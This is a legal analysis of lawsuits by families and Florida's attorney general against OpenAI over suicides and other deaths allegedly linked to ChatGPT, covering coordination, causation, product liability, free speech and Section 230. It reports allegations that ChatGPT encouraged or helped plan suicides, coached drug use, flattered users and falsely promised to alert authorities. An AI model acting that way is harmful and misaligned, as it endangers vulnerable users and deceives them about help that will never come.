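| November 6, 2025 | Kirk and Alicia Shamblin, over Zane, 23 | Los Angeles | Yes |
| November 6, 2025 | Karen Enneking, over Joshua, 26 | San Francisco | Yes |
| November 6, 2025 | Cedric Lacey, over Amaurie, 17 | San Francisco | Yes |
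| November 6, 2025 | Jennifer Fox, over her husband, Joe Ceccanti, 48 | Los Angeles | Yes |
| December 11, 2025 | The estate of Suzanne Adams, 83, whom her son killed | San Francisco | Yes |
| December 29, 2025 | The estate of that son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, over his suicide | Federal court, San Francisco | No |
| January 2026 | A mother (the *Gray* case), over her son, 40 | Los Angeles | Yes |
| May 12, 2026 | Sam Nelson's parents, over his accidental overdose | San Francisco | Not in the first 12 |
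| June 2026 | A Canadian mother, over her daughter, 24 | California state court | Not in the first 12 |
| October 14, 2026 | Mathias Habib's family, over his death at 15 | San Francisco | Yes |
| October 2026 | The parents of a woman with epilepsy | California state court | Not in the first 12 |

Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* covers the Canadian case. Two of the other 2026 suits are about medical advice. Nelson's parents allege that GPT-4o acted as an unlicensed medical adviser and "drug coach" to their 19-year-old son, according to Daily Journal's *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use* (2026). The parents of a Chinese woman allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

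People who survived a suicidal crisis have also sued. One is a California man with bipolar disorder who says ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*.

The earliest suits make nearly the same claims. The Raines and the four families who sued in November all allege a design defect, failure to warn, negligence, unfair business practices and wrongful death, according to a petition by the November plaintiffs' lawyers that accompanies San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). The four November families also argue that OpenAI violated California's criminal law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, and the Shamblins argue that it violated the manslaughter law as well.

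Those two additions are civil claims, though they sound like criminal charges. Under a doctrine called negligence per se, a plaintiff can show that a defendant was careless by proving that it violated a safety law. A family that wins this way gets damages, but the defendant is not convicted of a crime. The argument is risky for the families because "deliberately" suggests that someone intended to help a person die, and a chatbot's intent is an unusual thing to prove. The ordinary negligence claim does not require proof of intent.

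Tech Justice Law added invasion of privacy to the list of claims when it announced the Habib suit and two others in October 2026. In Lacey's case, it is asking for court orders as well as money.

### One judge for the California cases

Coordination brings similar cases from different California courts before one judge, who can rule once on the disputes over law and evidence that the cases share. Each family keeps its own claim and may still get its own trial.

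Judge Stephen Murphy held a hearing on January 30, 2026, and ordered 12 cases to be coordinated on February 3. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported 13. The 13th is probably Taylor Rose Knowlton's suit, which Murphy left out because he had seen no sign that the other parties had received proper notice of it.

OpenAI supported coordination. The Raines and First County Bank, which is suing for Adams's estate, opposed it. Edelson PC represents both, and Murphy didn't record the firm's reasons in his order. The Raines had the most to lose from a delay, since theirs was the oldest case and OpenAI had already answered their complaint. Murphy then paused all 12 cases until a permanent judge took over. The lawyers still had to discuss unfinished exchanges of evidence but could not ask the court to rule on them, and OpenAI could not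 continue challenging the complaints. Murphy did not set a trial date in the order.

Ethan Schulman, the permanent judge, approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs in August 2026, consisting of four lead lawyers, a liaison and a six-member steering committee, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). He warned them to work together "without undue disagreement or delay" and said he would reorganize the team if they did not. The warning may reflect earlier differences between two of the plaintiffs' law firms. According to the petition, Tech Justice Law helped prepare the Raines' original complaint with Edelson PC but no longer represents the family, and the two firms' clients later took opposite sides on coordination.

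The group grew from 12 cases to 33 in ten months, and not all of them concern suicides. Of the first 12 cases, at least six concern a suicide and one concerns Adams's killing, while Brooks and several other plaintiffs are alive.

OpenAI says in its court filings that ChatGPT is a service, which would put it outside strict liability, according to The San Francisco Focal. The families answer that OpenAI's design choices, such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety, are defects. If OpenAI wins this point, the families would have to rely on negligence instead. On December 1, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the families as still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible.

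### Two estates, two questions

The killing in Connecticut led to two lawsuits, one over each death. Adams's estate sued OpenAI and its business partner Microsoft, as Fortune (2025) reported. Eighteen days later, Soelberg's estate sued in federal court over his death.

OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to pause the federal case because it overlapped with the state-court case, but he refused on April 13, 2026. Daily Journal (2026) reported that he had "substantial doubt" that the state-court case would resolve everything in the federal one. Both estates bring the same kinds of claims, but one case concerns whether ChatGPT contributed to a killing and the other whether it contributed to a suicide.

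The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* quotes Seeborg's statement in the order that the two questions were "not necessarily coextensive". An AI model could have reasonable safeguards against one danger and none against the other. Florida's lawyers blur this distinction when they list two suicides as examples of ChatGPT "fueling violence". Seeborg let the federal case go ahead but did not rule on whether its allegations are true.

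### What Florida takes from the families

Florida says ChatGPT encouraged three suicides, those of Raine, Enneking and Shamblin, and all three are the subject of lawsuits in the San Francisco group. The state relies on complaints filed by the parents of Raine and Enneking, and on a press report about Shamblin.

The Florida Attorney General's Office also took the Florida State University gunman's conversations with ChatGPT from a private lawsuit, which one victim's widow had filed in a Florida federal court three weeks earlier. This is more surprising than the borrowing from California, because the office was running its own criminal investigation of OpenAI over the shooting.

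Florida's allegations therefore don't corroborate the families'. If the Raines misquoted a message, the state has repeated the mistake, so a quotation that appears in both lawsuits is still only one piece of evidence. Copying can also add errors, as it did with the state's claim about Raine's suicide note. The families' lawyers make mistakes too, giving Enneking's age as 32 in one place in their petition and 26 in another.

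The seven November suits are not fully independent of one another either. The same lawyers wrote them, and their petition describes the same design failings in every case, including stored personal details, human-like mannerisms, flattery and constant availability. The lawyers also acknowledge that the first suit against OpenAI drew heavily on their earlier cases against Character.AI. Some of the resemblance between the complaints therefore comes from how lawyers draft them.

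No one has alleged that Enneking and Shamblin knew each other, and each had his own long exchange with ChatGPT. If the full logs show similar replies to both men, that would be real evidence of a pattern, and much better evidence than the number of complaints that quote the logs.

Florida will need those logs for trial. Another plaintiff's complaint proves nothing there, so the state would have to get the conversations from OpenAI or the families, and perhaps call relatives as witnesses. It can demand records from OpenAI in its own case, and it may also benefit from evidence gathered in California. The petition predicted sworn testimony from at least 20 company employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses. Florida's lawyers could learn much from that testimony if the California court's confidentiality orders let them see it.

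A family can settle its own claim without consulting Florida, and many companies ask for confidentiality when they settle. If a family settled before going to trial, Florida would keep its case and could still demand OpenAI's records, but it might lose the chance to use evidence that would have come out there.

### The deaths Florida leaves out

Florida's case also omits Amaurie Lacey, a 17-year-old from Georgia who died on June 2, 2025, even though his father sued almost seven months before the state did. The father filed on the same day as Karen Enneking, in the same court and with the same lawyers. He alleges that ChatGPT made his son psychologically dependent over several weeks and then gave him information that he used to end his life.

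In paragraph 77 of its complaint, the Florida Attorney General's Office writes that there have been "several instances" of AI, including ChatGPT, encouraging adolescents to harm themselves or others, and even to end their lives. It then describes only one suicide, Raine's. Including Lacey's case would have added a second minor and made "several" easier to defend. Lacey was not a Floridian, but that doesn't explain the omission, since Raine wasn't one either. Perhaps the state's lawyers preferred Raine's case because his parents had published so many of his messages.

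Florida also omits Joe Ceccanti, whom Tech Justice Law places in Oregon, and the 40-year-old in the *Gray* case. Lawsuits over both deaths were filed months before June 2026. These omissions matter less because the state's case already included two adult suicides, and more would have added little to a case about what OpenAI told consumers.

Mathias Habib's family sued in October, after Florida had filed its complaint and its request for a temporary injunction. The state could amend its complaint to add him, and his case might help it more than Lacey's would, because the state wants a court to restrict the current product. According to the family's lawsuit, Habib first expressed suicidal ideation to ChatGPT in late March 2026, when most of the safeguards that OpenAI now cites in its defense were already in place.

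Tech Justice Law also says that Habib had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. If so, OpenAI could not argue, as it does about Raine, that he was at risk long before he used the chatbot. But this account comes from his family's lawyers, and the police could have missed a cause because teenagers can hide distress well.

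Before using Habib's case, Florida's lawyers would also need to check what OpenAI knew about his age and whether his account was linked to a parent's. Those facts would affect which safeguards should have been on, and so which of them failed.

### How the two kinds of lawsuit differ

| | Florida's lawsuit | The families' lawsuits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who sues | The attorney general | Relatives or the dead person's estate |
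| Whose harm counts | Consumers and the public in Florida | The person who died and the surviving family |
| What the plaintiff must prove | For deception, that OpenAI was likely to mislead reasonable consumers; for negligence and defects, that it caused harm to Floridians | That a defect, a missing warning or carelessness helped cause this person's death |
| What the plaintiff can win | Civil penalties, damages and court orders | Damages and court orders |
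| Who gets the money | Penalties go to the state | The family or estate |
| Does the result bind the other side's cases? | No | No, but Florida might be able to use a finding against OpenAI |

The difference is clearest in the case of Joshua Enneking, a Floridian who appears in both kinds of lawsuit. Under Florida's Wrongful Death Act, only a dead person's representative can sue for the death, so the attorney general cannot win the damages Enneking's mother is seeking. The state uses his death to support its claims that ChatGPT is dangerous and that OpenAI hid the danger, while his mother has to prove that ChatGPT helped cause his death.

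The state can more easily win at least one claim, because its deception claim doesn't depend on what caused a death. A family that cannot prove causation loses its wrongful-death claim, even if OpenAI's advertising was misleading. The families also bring an unfair-business-practices claim that resembles Florida's consumer-protection counts, but a wrongful-death verdict would be worth far more to them.

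Florida's consumer-protection law sends civil penalties to the state's general funds. It also lets the attorney general seek damages on behalf of consumers, so some money could reach people who paid for ChatGPT. But any refund would be small, and the Raines and the Shamblins do not live in Florida. The families could gain mostly indirect benefits from a state victory, such as documents that become public or a court order that makes ChatGPT safer for other people's children.

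The state and the families can also settle without each other's permission, and they have different reasons for accepting or refusing a deal. A parent may need money, want to avoid a trial about a child's private messages, or refuse any deal that keeps those messages secret. An attorney general answers to voters and may care more about a public promise from OpenAI to change its product.

### Could one result decide the other?

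A defeat for the families would not bind Florida, because courts don't normally hold a party to a ruling in a case it had no chance to argue. If a San Francisco jury decided that ChatGPT did not cause Adam Raine's death, the state could still present his conversations in its Highlands County case, though they would be less persuasive.

If OpenAI lost one case, the effect on the other would depend largely on which state's court had ruled. California courts sometimes let a new plaintiff rely on an earlier finding against a defendant who fully argued the issue, but Florida courts generally require both cases to have the same parties. A state court usually has to give another state's judgment the effect it would have in the state that issued it, so Florida might be able to use a California finding against OpenAI, while the families would struggle to use a Florida one. Both judges would have some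 discretion, and OpenAI would strongly contest whether the issue was the same.

That last objection could be strong. In their petition, the November plaintiffs' lawyers say all eight cases then at issue involve the "same version" of ChatGPT. All eight involve GPT-4o, but OpenAI updated that model several times, and Raine mostly used earlier versions than Shamblin did in his last months. A finding that Shamblin's last version was defective would not automatically apply to the versions Raine used, and it would be even weaker evidence about GPT-5.5.

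Judges can also follow a ruling because they find it convincing. The private lawsuits over the university shooting may influence Florida's case the most, because a federal court in Florida will probably decide them under Florida law. OpenAI has told that court that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The first argument would be harder to make about Shamblin, who repeatedly told ChatGPT what he was about to do. Even so, a ruling on whether ChatGPT counts as a product under Florida law would probably influence the Highlands County court more than any ruling from San Francisco.

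### Keller Postman's role

Keller Postman, a private plaintiffs' firm, represents the State of Florida in this case. States often hire such firms to sue large companies, which can produce more documents than a government office's lawyers can read. The Raines and the families who sued in November have their own lawyers.

Florida law lets the attorney general pay outside lawyers a share of what the state wins if he first finds in writing that this is cost-effective and in the public interest. The law caps the total fee at $50 million and requires government lawyers to keep control of the case. If Keller Postman is working on those terms, it has a financial reason to prefer a large payment over a change in how ChatGPT responds to suicidal users. Uthmeier's office would have to make sure that any settlement addressed both the payment and ChatGPT's responses.

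The arrangement isn't evidence for or against the allegations. OpenAI may point out that private lawyers stand to profit from the state's case, but the same is true of most of the families' cases, and who pays the lawyers doesn't change the meaning of a transcript.

### Eight more states

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the attorneys general of eight more states sued OpenAI in their own state courts on October 14, 2026, and that suicide is among the harms they allege. The states are Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia.

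The other states' suits mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming, especially to parents, that its products were safe when they were harmful. Suicide is central to the families' suits, but the states cite it as one example of the harm, along with violence, dangerous medical advice, delusions and bad tax advice. Like Florida, they also object to sycophancy, imitated emotion and the collection of children's data. Some add other claims, such as Montana's under its privacy law and Iowa's over OpenAI's testing of autonomous AI agents.

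The eight states coordinated their lawsuits and share the same counsel, and Bernard and Hendrix found large identical passages in the complaints. The number of states is therefore a poor guide to the strength of the evidence, just as Florida's quotations don't independently confirm the Raines'. All eight attorneys general thought the allegations were worth bringing, but their offices may not have investigated them separately.

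OpenAI now has to defend similar claims in nine state courts, including Florida's, under nine different consumer-protection laws, and a loss in one would encourage the other states. Bernard and Hendrix compare the new suits to the states' claims against Meta over social media, which ended in a settlement in August 2026. If the OpenAI cases end the same way, the states could win money and new protections for minors without any court deciding whether ChatGPT contributed to a suicide. The families' cases in San Francisco are more likely to resolve that question, if at least one reaches a verdict.

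## Can Florida law hold OpenAI liable for a suicide?

Florida law could probably support a claim that OpenAI is liable for a suicide, but the state's lawsuit is not the best way to bring one. Attorney General James Uthmeier can win on deception without proving that ChatGPT caused anyone's death, but to win damages over a suicide, he would have to prove that ChatGPT caused it and show that he has the right to sue over the death.

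No Florida appeals court has issued a reported decision on whether a chatbot company can be liable for a user's suicide, so both sides have to argue from older cases about doctors, games and guns.

| Claim | Must the state prove that ChatGPT contributed to a suicide? | Main obstacle | If that proof fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deceptive practices | No | Some slogans are too vague to be false | The claim survives |
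| Unfair practices | No, but it must prove substantial injury | ChatGPT's benefits to users | It can survive on other harms |
| Unconscionable practices | No | The count names no unfair contract term | Little changes |
| Fraud | No, but users must have relied on a false statement | Proving that OpenAI knew it was false | It can survive |
| Negligence and gross negligence | Yes, to recover for a suicide | The attorney general's right to sue; causation | The suicide part fails |
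| Design defect and failure to warn | Yes, to recover for a suicide | The same two, plus whether ChatGPT is a product | The suicide part fails |
| Public nuisance | Not for any particular death | Doubts about treating a product as a nuisance | It can survive on other harms |

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The closest precedent is a federal case in Orlando. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old Floridian, began using Character.AI in April 2023 and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google. She alleged that he had become dependent on characters that behaved like real people.

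The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida to dismiss the case. Her *Order* (2025), issued in May, dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but let the others proceed, including negligence, product liability and a claim under FDUTPA, the state's consumer-protection law.

The ruling has strict limits because Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and a federal trial judge's reading of Florida law does not bind the Highlands County court. *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (Rinkerman, 2026) reports that she refused to allow an early appeal in July 2025. Law360's *P.J. v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* reports that Google and Character Technologies agreed in January 2026 to settle lawsuits over harm to young users, including two suicides. Garcia's case also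 settled, so no jury weighed her evidence and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning.

Garcia's lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project called the decision "truly historic" in *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025). Law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, suggested that early wins like this one might give plaintiffs "false hope." Both could be right, since a case that survives a motion to dismiss often leads the company to negotiate a settlement, even if the plaintiff would have lost at trial.

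Two rulings in 2026 did not address liability. In April, Judge Richard Seeborg let the suit over Stein-Erik Soelberg's suicide proceed, and in September another ruling returned Florida's case to state court.

### Are OpenAI's safety slogans factual claims?

Under FDUTPA, the state has to show that OpenAI was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, but it doesn't need to find a parent who relied on a particular advertisement. A Florida appeals court said so in 2004, in a case an earlier attorney general brought against the hotel company Wyndham.

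But a company can't deceive anyone with puffery, the legal term for a boast too vague to be true or false. OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission" is close to puffery, because no test could show whether it is true. The slogan "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" is much easier to check, because "by default" describes what happens when nobody changes the settings. By default, parents get no alerts, since a parent and teenager must first link their accounts.

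OpenAI could answer that "helps" is a weaker promise than "keeps", and that its teen protections do switch on automatically for users it identifies as minors. It could also cite its warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes. A Georgia judge relied partly on such warnings in 2025 when she ruled for OpenAI in a defamation case. But a general warning seems a weak answer here, because a parent who reads it will expect mistakes like a wrong date in a history essay, not help with a suicide plan.

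The Florida Attorney General's Office also accuses OpenAI of hiding the risk that ChatGPT would promote self-harm. This claim may be stronger than the claim about slogans, at least for the period before August 26, 2025, when OpenAI publicly admitted that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. The state would need internal records showing that the company knew this before that date.

Conway's ruling suggests that Florida could also argue that ChatGPT's false statements were deceptive practices by OpenAI. She held that Garcia had adequately alleged deception partly because Character.AI's characters insisted they were real people. Florida's lawyers could say the same about ChatGPT's alleged promise to Enneking that it would alert the authorities, which Tech Justice Law, representing his mother, calls "a lie". The promise would be an unusually good example of deception because it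 involved a Floridian and a safety feature that didn't exist.

OpenAI would reply that a made-up answer is an error, not a business practice. The similar false promise to Allan Brooks weakens that reply, but two examples are still few, so the state would want to search OpenAI's records for more.

Fraud is harder to prove than deception. Florida law generally requires a false statement of fact, knowledge that it was false, an intention that people act on it, and harm to someone who acted on it. The state alleges that OpenAI "has known, or should have known" that ChatGPT was unsafe for teenagers, but "should have known" describes carelessness. The state also gives no date for the "safe by default" post. If OpenAI published it after launching parental controls in September 2025, Adam Raine, Enneking and Zane Shamblin could not have relied on it because they had already died.

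### When is a practice unfair?

Florida's lawyers plead two definitions of unfairness. Under the stricter one, a practice is unfair only if it causes substantial injury, consumers could not reasonably have avoided that injury, and the practice's benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

OpenAI can point to the many people ChatGPT helps, including young people who say its mental health advice was useful. But the definition weighs the benefits of the *practice*, so the state doesn't have to prove that the world would be better off without ChatGPT. It could instead argue that agreeing with a suicidal user, or promising a rescue that won't come, benefits almost nobody. This is a better argument than the state's broader claim that ChatGPT's dangers, including the possible extinction of humanity, outweigh any benefit.

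Whether users could have avoided the harm depends on who they were. A parent who couldn't see a child's chats had little chance of preventing it. OpenAI would say that an adult could have stopped using ChatGPT, and the state would answer that people in a suicidal crisis often can't protect themselves.

The unconscionability count looks weaker. The state's own definition requires contract terms that unreasonably favor OpenAI. In this count, the state objects to the take-it-or-leave-it terms of use in general, but then complains about missing safety features, which aren't contract terms.

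Kentucky, like Florida, has chosen consumer law. It sued Character Technologies in early 2026 over allegedly unfair and deceptive acts, according to Frances and Pierre (2026).

### Does FDUTPA exclude deaths?

Under section 501.212 of the Florida Statutes, the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act (FDUTPA) does not apply to "a claim for personal injury or death". This exclusion is the most direct obstacle to using the act over a suicide.

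The state's best argument is that it is not bringing that kind of claim. A civil penalty punishes a company for misleading the public, and an injunction stops it from doing so again, but neither compensates anyone for a death. If a carmaker falsely advertised its brakes as tested, the state could seek a penalty for the advertisement even after some of the cars had crashed. It would be strange if deaths in those crashes protected the carmaker from the penalty.

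OpenAI's best reply is that the state also asks for damages and describes consumers' injuries largely as self-harm, addiction and violence. On that basis, a judge might decide that part of the case is a personal-injury suit, whatever the state calls it.

The court would most likely let Florida seek penalties, court orders, and refunds for people who paid for a product that OpenAI had misdescribed, but not damages based on someone's death. Florida could still use the deaths as evidence that the danger was real and that consumers would have wanted to know about it, although OpenAI would probably ask the judge to limit such emotional testimony.

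The Garcia ruling doesn't settle the point. Conway let an FDUTPA claim proceed in a case about a death but did not discuss the exclusion. The defendants had argued instead that the plaintiff failed to allege that the deception harmed her son.

### Does a suicide break the chain of causation?

Courts have traditionally treated suicide as an intervening act, a new decision that breaks the link between an earlier wrong and a death. Courts make several exceptions. A jail or hospital may have to protect people in its custody from suicide. A defendant may also be liable if its wrong caused a mental illness that left the person unable to understand or resist the act. More generally, Florida courts do not let a defendant escape liability because of a foreseeable intervening act.

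The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida treated suicide mainly as a question of duty. In cases against defendants including a bank and a law firm, Florida appeals courts have held that a defendant is not liable for a suicide it had no legal duty to prevent. Garcia conceded that Character Technologies never had physical custody of her son. She argued that its control over the app was enough, but Conway noted that she had cited no legal authority for that argument.

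Conway nevertheless found a duty under *McCain v. Florida Power*, a 1992 Florida Supreme Court decision holding that anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others must take reasonable care to reduce it. She reasoned that Character Technologies had released an app whose dangers it allegedly knew about and could control. She did not decide whether the suicide was an intervening act.

The state's best precedent is probably *Chirillo v. Granicz*, which the Florida Supreme Court decided in 2016. A woman told her doctor's office that she had stopped taking her antidepressant and felt unwell. The doctor prescribed a different drug without seeing her, and she died by suicide the next day. The court held that he had no duty to prevent an outpatient's suicide but did have the ordinary duty to treat her carefully. A jury had to decide whether her death was a foreseeable result of careless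 treatment.

By analogy, the state could concede that OpenAI had no duty to prevent every user's suicide and argue only that once ChatGPT replied to someone who said he was planning to die, the reply had to be reasonably careful. OpenAI would answer that a doctor's duty comes from a professional relationship and that it never agreed to treat anyone.

Foreseeability is the easier part for the state, since OpenAI already had rules for conversations about suicide and Shamblin announced his plans repeatedly.

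Proving that ChatGPT caused a suicide is harder. Plaintiffs in Florida negligence cases must normally show that the defendant's carelessness more likely than not caused the harm. OpenAI says in the Raine case that Adam had been at risk for years. AEI's *Suicides settlements and unresolved chatbot issues* also quotes the company as saying that ChatGPT repeatedly refused to respond to many of his questions about self-harm. If a jury thought the person would probably have died at the same time without ChatGPT, the claim would fail even if ChatGPT's replies were appalling.

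Enneking's case supports a more specific theory. If he was waiting for the help ChatGPT had promised, the promise might have stopped him from seeking help elsewhere. Under Florida law, a person who undertakes to protect someone must use reasonable care, particularly if the other person relies on the undertaking. But OpenAI itself had not undertaken to protect him. ChatGPT generated the promise, and no Florida court has clearly decided whether such a promise counts as an undertaking.

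Since 2023, Florida law has also generally barred people who are more than half to blame for their own harm from recovering damages in a negligence case. In a private suit over a suicide, OpenAI could ask a jury to put most of the blame on the person who died. It is less clear how the rule would apply to a case brought by the state.

### Is a chatbot more than a source of information?

OpenAI will want the judge to see ChatGPT as similar to a library. In 1979 a federal judge in Florida dismissed a suit by a teenager who blamed television violence for a killing he committed. Another court rejected a mother's claim that the game Dungeons & Dragons had led to her son's suicide. In such cases, the publisher or broadcaster had sent the same material to everyone and knew nothing about the person who was harmed.

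ChatGPT differs from a book in ways that help the state. It can respond to signs that a user is in danger, and sometimes did. Raine told it about his suicide attempts, and Shamblin told it about his preparations. It answered each of them individually, so their families or the state can point to a particular reply and ask what a careful one would have been.

The comparison with a human helper is imperfect too. Deliberately assisting a suicide is manslaughter under Florida's criminal law, but the state does not use that law against OpenAI. If it did, it would have the same difficulty proving intent as the families who rely on California's version. According to McGuireWoods (2025), a law firm, Shamblin's parents try to get around this difficulty by alleging that OpenAI deliberately encouraged suicide through ChatGPT's design. That seems a stretch, since choosing to make a chatbot warm and agreeable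 is very different from choosing to help someone die.

In a negligence claim, where intent doesn't matter, the main dispute would be whether a warning typed into ChatGPT counts as a warning to OpenAI. OpenAI can argue that no human there knew about Shamblin. The state can respond that OpenAI chose to let software handle suicidal users alone and should not benefit from arranging for nobody to see their messages. That argument is persuasive for a user who announced his plans for hours, but much weaker for someone who asked one ambiguous question.

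Liability also depends on the type of reply. Neutral information available on a public website is the weakest basis for it. Helping someone plan suicide, or discouraging him from letting others find out, is the strongest. General encouragement falls in between, and the state's accounts of Raine and Shamblin contain a good deal of it.

### Is ChatGPT a product?

Strict liability in Florida applies to products. Courts developed the rule with objects such as cars and water heaters in mind, and they have usually refused to treat words and ideas as products.

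Judge Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida held that Character.AI was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims came from defects in the app, but not to the extent that they came from the ideas or expressions in it. The defects included missing age checks, the lack of a way to report problems and the characters' human mannerisms. Mondaq's *How generative AI cos can navigate product liability claims* describes the question as still open after the ruling. That is true for later courts, but Conway did answer it for Garcia's claims.

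Conway relied partly on a Florida trial court's 2022 decision that the Lyft app was a product. A driver using the app had hit the plaintiff, who argued that the app's design distracted drivers. The Florida judge ruled at a later stage than Conway did, after the parties could present evidence. But it is easier to separate a distracting screen from its content than to separate a chatbot's personality from its words.

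Part of Florida's complaint falls on the wrong side of Conway's line between design and content. The state's main example in the design-defect count is that ChatGPT "proactively" makes suggestions about self-harm, which sounds like an objection to content. The state would do better to stress the memory feature, the missing human review, the training that rewarded agreement, and the safeguards that weakened over a long conversation. These are engineering choices that can be described without quoting anything ChatGPT wrote.

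OpenAI can answer that this is a lawyer's trick, because a memory feature doesn't kill anyone and the harm comes only from what the chatbot expresses. Conway replied in Garcia that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. Taken literally, that reasoning would turn almost any complaint about a chatbot's words into a complaint about its design, and an appeals court might not accept it.

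The state has also complicated its own position by calling ChatGPT a "product subject to Florida's strict product liability laws" in some counts, while its children's-data count depends on ChatGPT being an "online service" under federal privacy law. OpenAI will surely quote this, but the contradiction isn't fatal. The two laws use the words for different purposes, and the court in Garcia also said that an app can have features of both a product and a service.

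If ChatGPT is a product, Florida's test for a design defect is fairly generous to plaintiffs. In 2015 the Florida Supreme Court confirmed that a plaintiff can win by showing that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, without proving that a safer design was available. Most people would not expect a chatbot used for homework to praise a suicide plan. National Law Review asks whether the usual design-defect tests can apply to large language models at all. One difficulty is that the same model gives different answers to the same question, so a bad reply alone does not show what is wrong with the design.

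To prove causation on failure to warn, the state must show that a warning would have changed something. Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the dangers, and Conway accepted that as enough at that stage. Raine's parents could say much the same. It is harder to know what a warning would have done for Enneking, who was an adult and may already have been suicidal when he came to rely on ChatGPT. A useful warning for him would have been that no human would see his messages.

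### Does the First Amendment protect ChatGPT's answers?

OpenAI's broadest defense is free speech. *Free speech or culpable conduct*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, finds strong support in earlier cases for the free speech argument that Character Technologies made. Courts have repeatedly dismissed negligence and product claims against media companies over speech that allegedly led to a suicide or killing.

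Conway accepted part of the argument, holding that the company could defend its users' right to receive speech, much as the US Supreme Court once let a beer seller challenge a law on behalf of its young male customers. But she was "not prepared to hold" that a large language model's output was speech "at this stage". The defendants had compared their chatbot to video games and social media but, in her view, had not explained why words strung together by a language model express anything. She drew on an opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company makes an expressive choice when it hands a decision to an AI system.

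Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* fairly called this a "punt", since Conway did not rule that chatbot output is unprotected. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argued that she was wrong to doubt that the output is speech. FIRE, a free-speech organization, filed a brief saying she had broken with a tradition of applying the First Amendment to new technologies, and elsewhere called her analysis "cursory".

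The critics have the stronger argument. People use ChatGPT to learn about politics, religion and medicine, and a state that banned it from criticizing the governor would be restricting speech. The protection could belong to the reader even if the software has no opinions. An appeals court may well hold that most chatbot output is speech.

That would not end the case, because some speech can lead to liability. In 2014 Minnesota's supreme court struck down the parts of a state law that banned advising or encouraging suicide, but upheld the ban on assisting it, even when the assistance consisted of words. If a Florida judge took the same approach, general encouragement might be protected, but help with a specific person's plan would not be. The state's strongest evidence would then be ChatGPT's alleged help to Raine and Enneking, and the affirmations that Shamblin received would count for less.

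*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), from a University of Minnesota law journal, takes a more favorable view of such suits, presenting them as familiar injury law applied to a new situation. A woman whose husband died at Florida State University is making a similar argument in Florida. She has told a federal court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

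The First Amendment is least likely to block the deception claims, because OpenAI's advertisements are its own commercial speech, and misleading commercial speech gets no protection. But the injunction that Stan describes raises serious First Amendment problems. If a judge barred all minors from ChatGPT or ordered OpenAI to stop it from using the first person, the government would be controlling in advance what people may read. In 2011, the US Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, and ChatGPT has far more educational uses than those games.

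### Does Section 230 protect OpenAI?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Because of this law, people generally can't sue a social media company over another user's post. The Florida Supreme Court applied it broadly in 2001, holding that it blocked a negligence suit against America Online over a user's conduct. That decision binds the Highlands County court.

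But the shield covers only other people's content, and a company loses it for content it helped create. Neither Shamblin nor any other user wrote ChatGPT's replies. During a 2023 hearing, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that the law would not protect AI-generated text. His remark was not a ruling, but it fits the law's wording well.

OpenAI's best argument would be that ChatGPT only rearranges material from its training data and the user's messages. That might work for an answer that quotes a web page, but it is weak for a personal farewell to Shamblin that did not exist until ChatGPT wrote it.

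Conway did not discuss Section 230 in her Garcia ruling. National Law Review expects AI companies to raise the defense in the California cases. Plaintiffs there and elsewhere have a second answer, borrowed from lawsuits over social media addiction. They say they are suing over design choices such as memory and human-like behavior, not over published content. The same argument would help them show that a chatbot is a product, but on either question a judge might decide that design and content are too closely connected to separate.

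The law does not protect OpenAI's own advertising, so the deception claims are again less likely to fail than the claims about what ChatGPT told someone who died.

### Can the attorney general sue for negligence?

In the negligence counts, the Florida Attorney General's Office says it "may bring claims at common law as the public interest requires" and cites no statute or case for this. But Florida courts have long recognized that the attorney general can go to court to protect public rights without specific permission from the legislature.

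But the power to sue doesn't by itself give the state a negligence claim. Negligence law compensates whoever was harmed, so a claim over Enneking's death belongs to his estate. In its negligence counts, the state says that OpenAI owed a duty to "the State" and that the state suffered damages, but it doesn't explain what it lost. It could try to prove that it spent more on emergency care or mental health services, but OpenAI would argue that such costs are only a side effect of injuries to other people.

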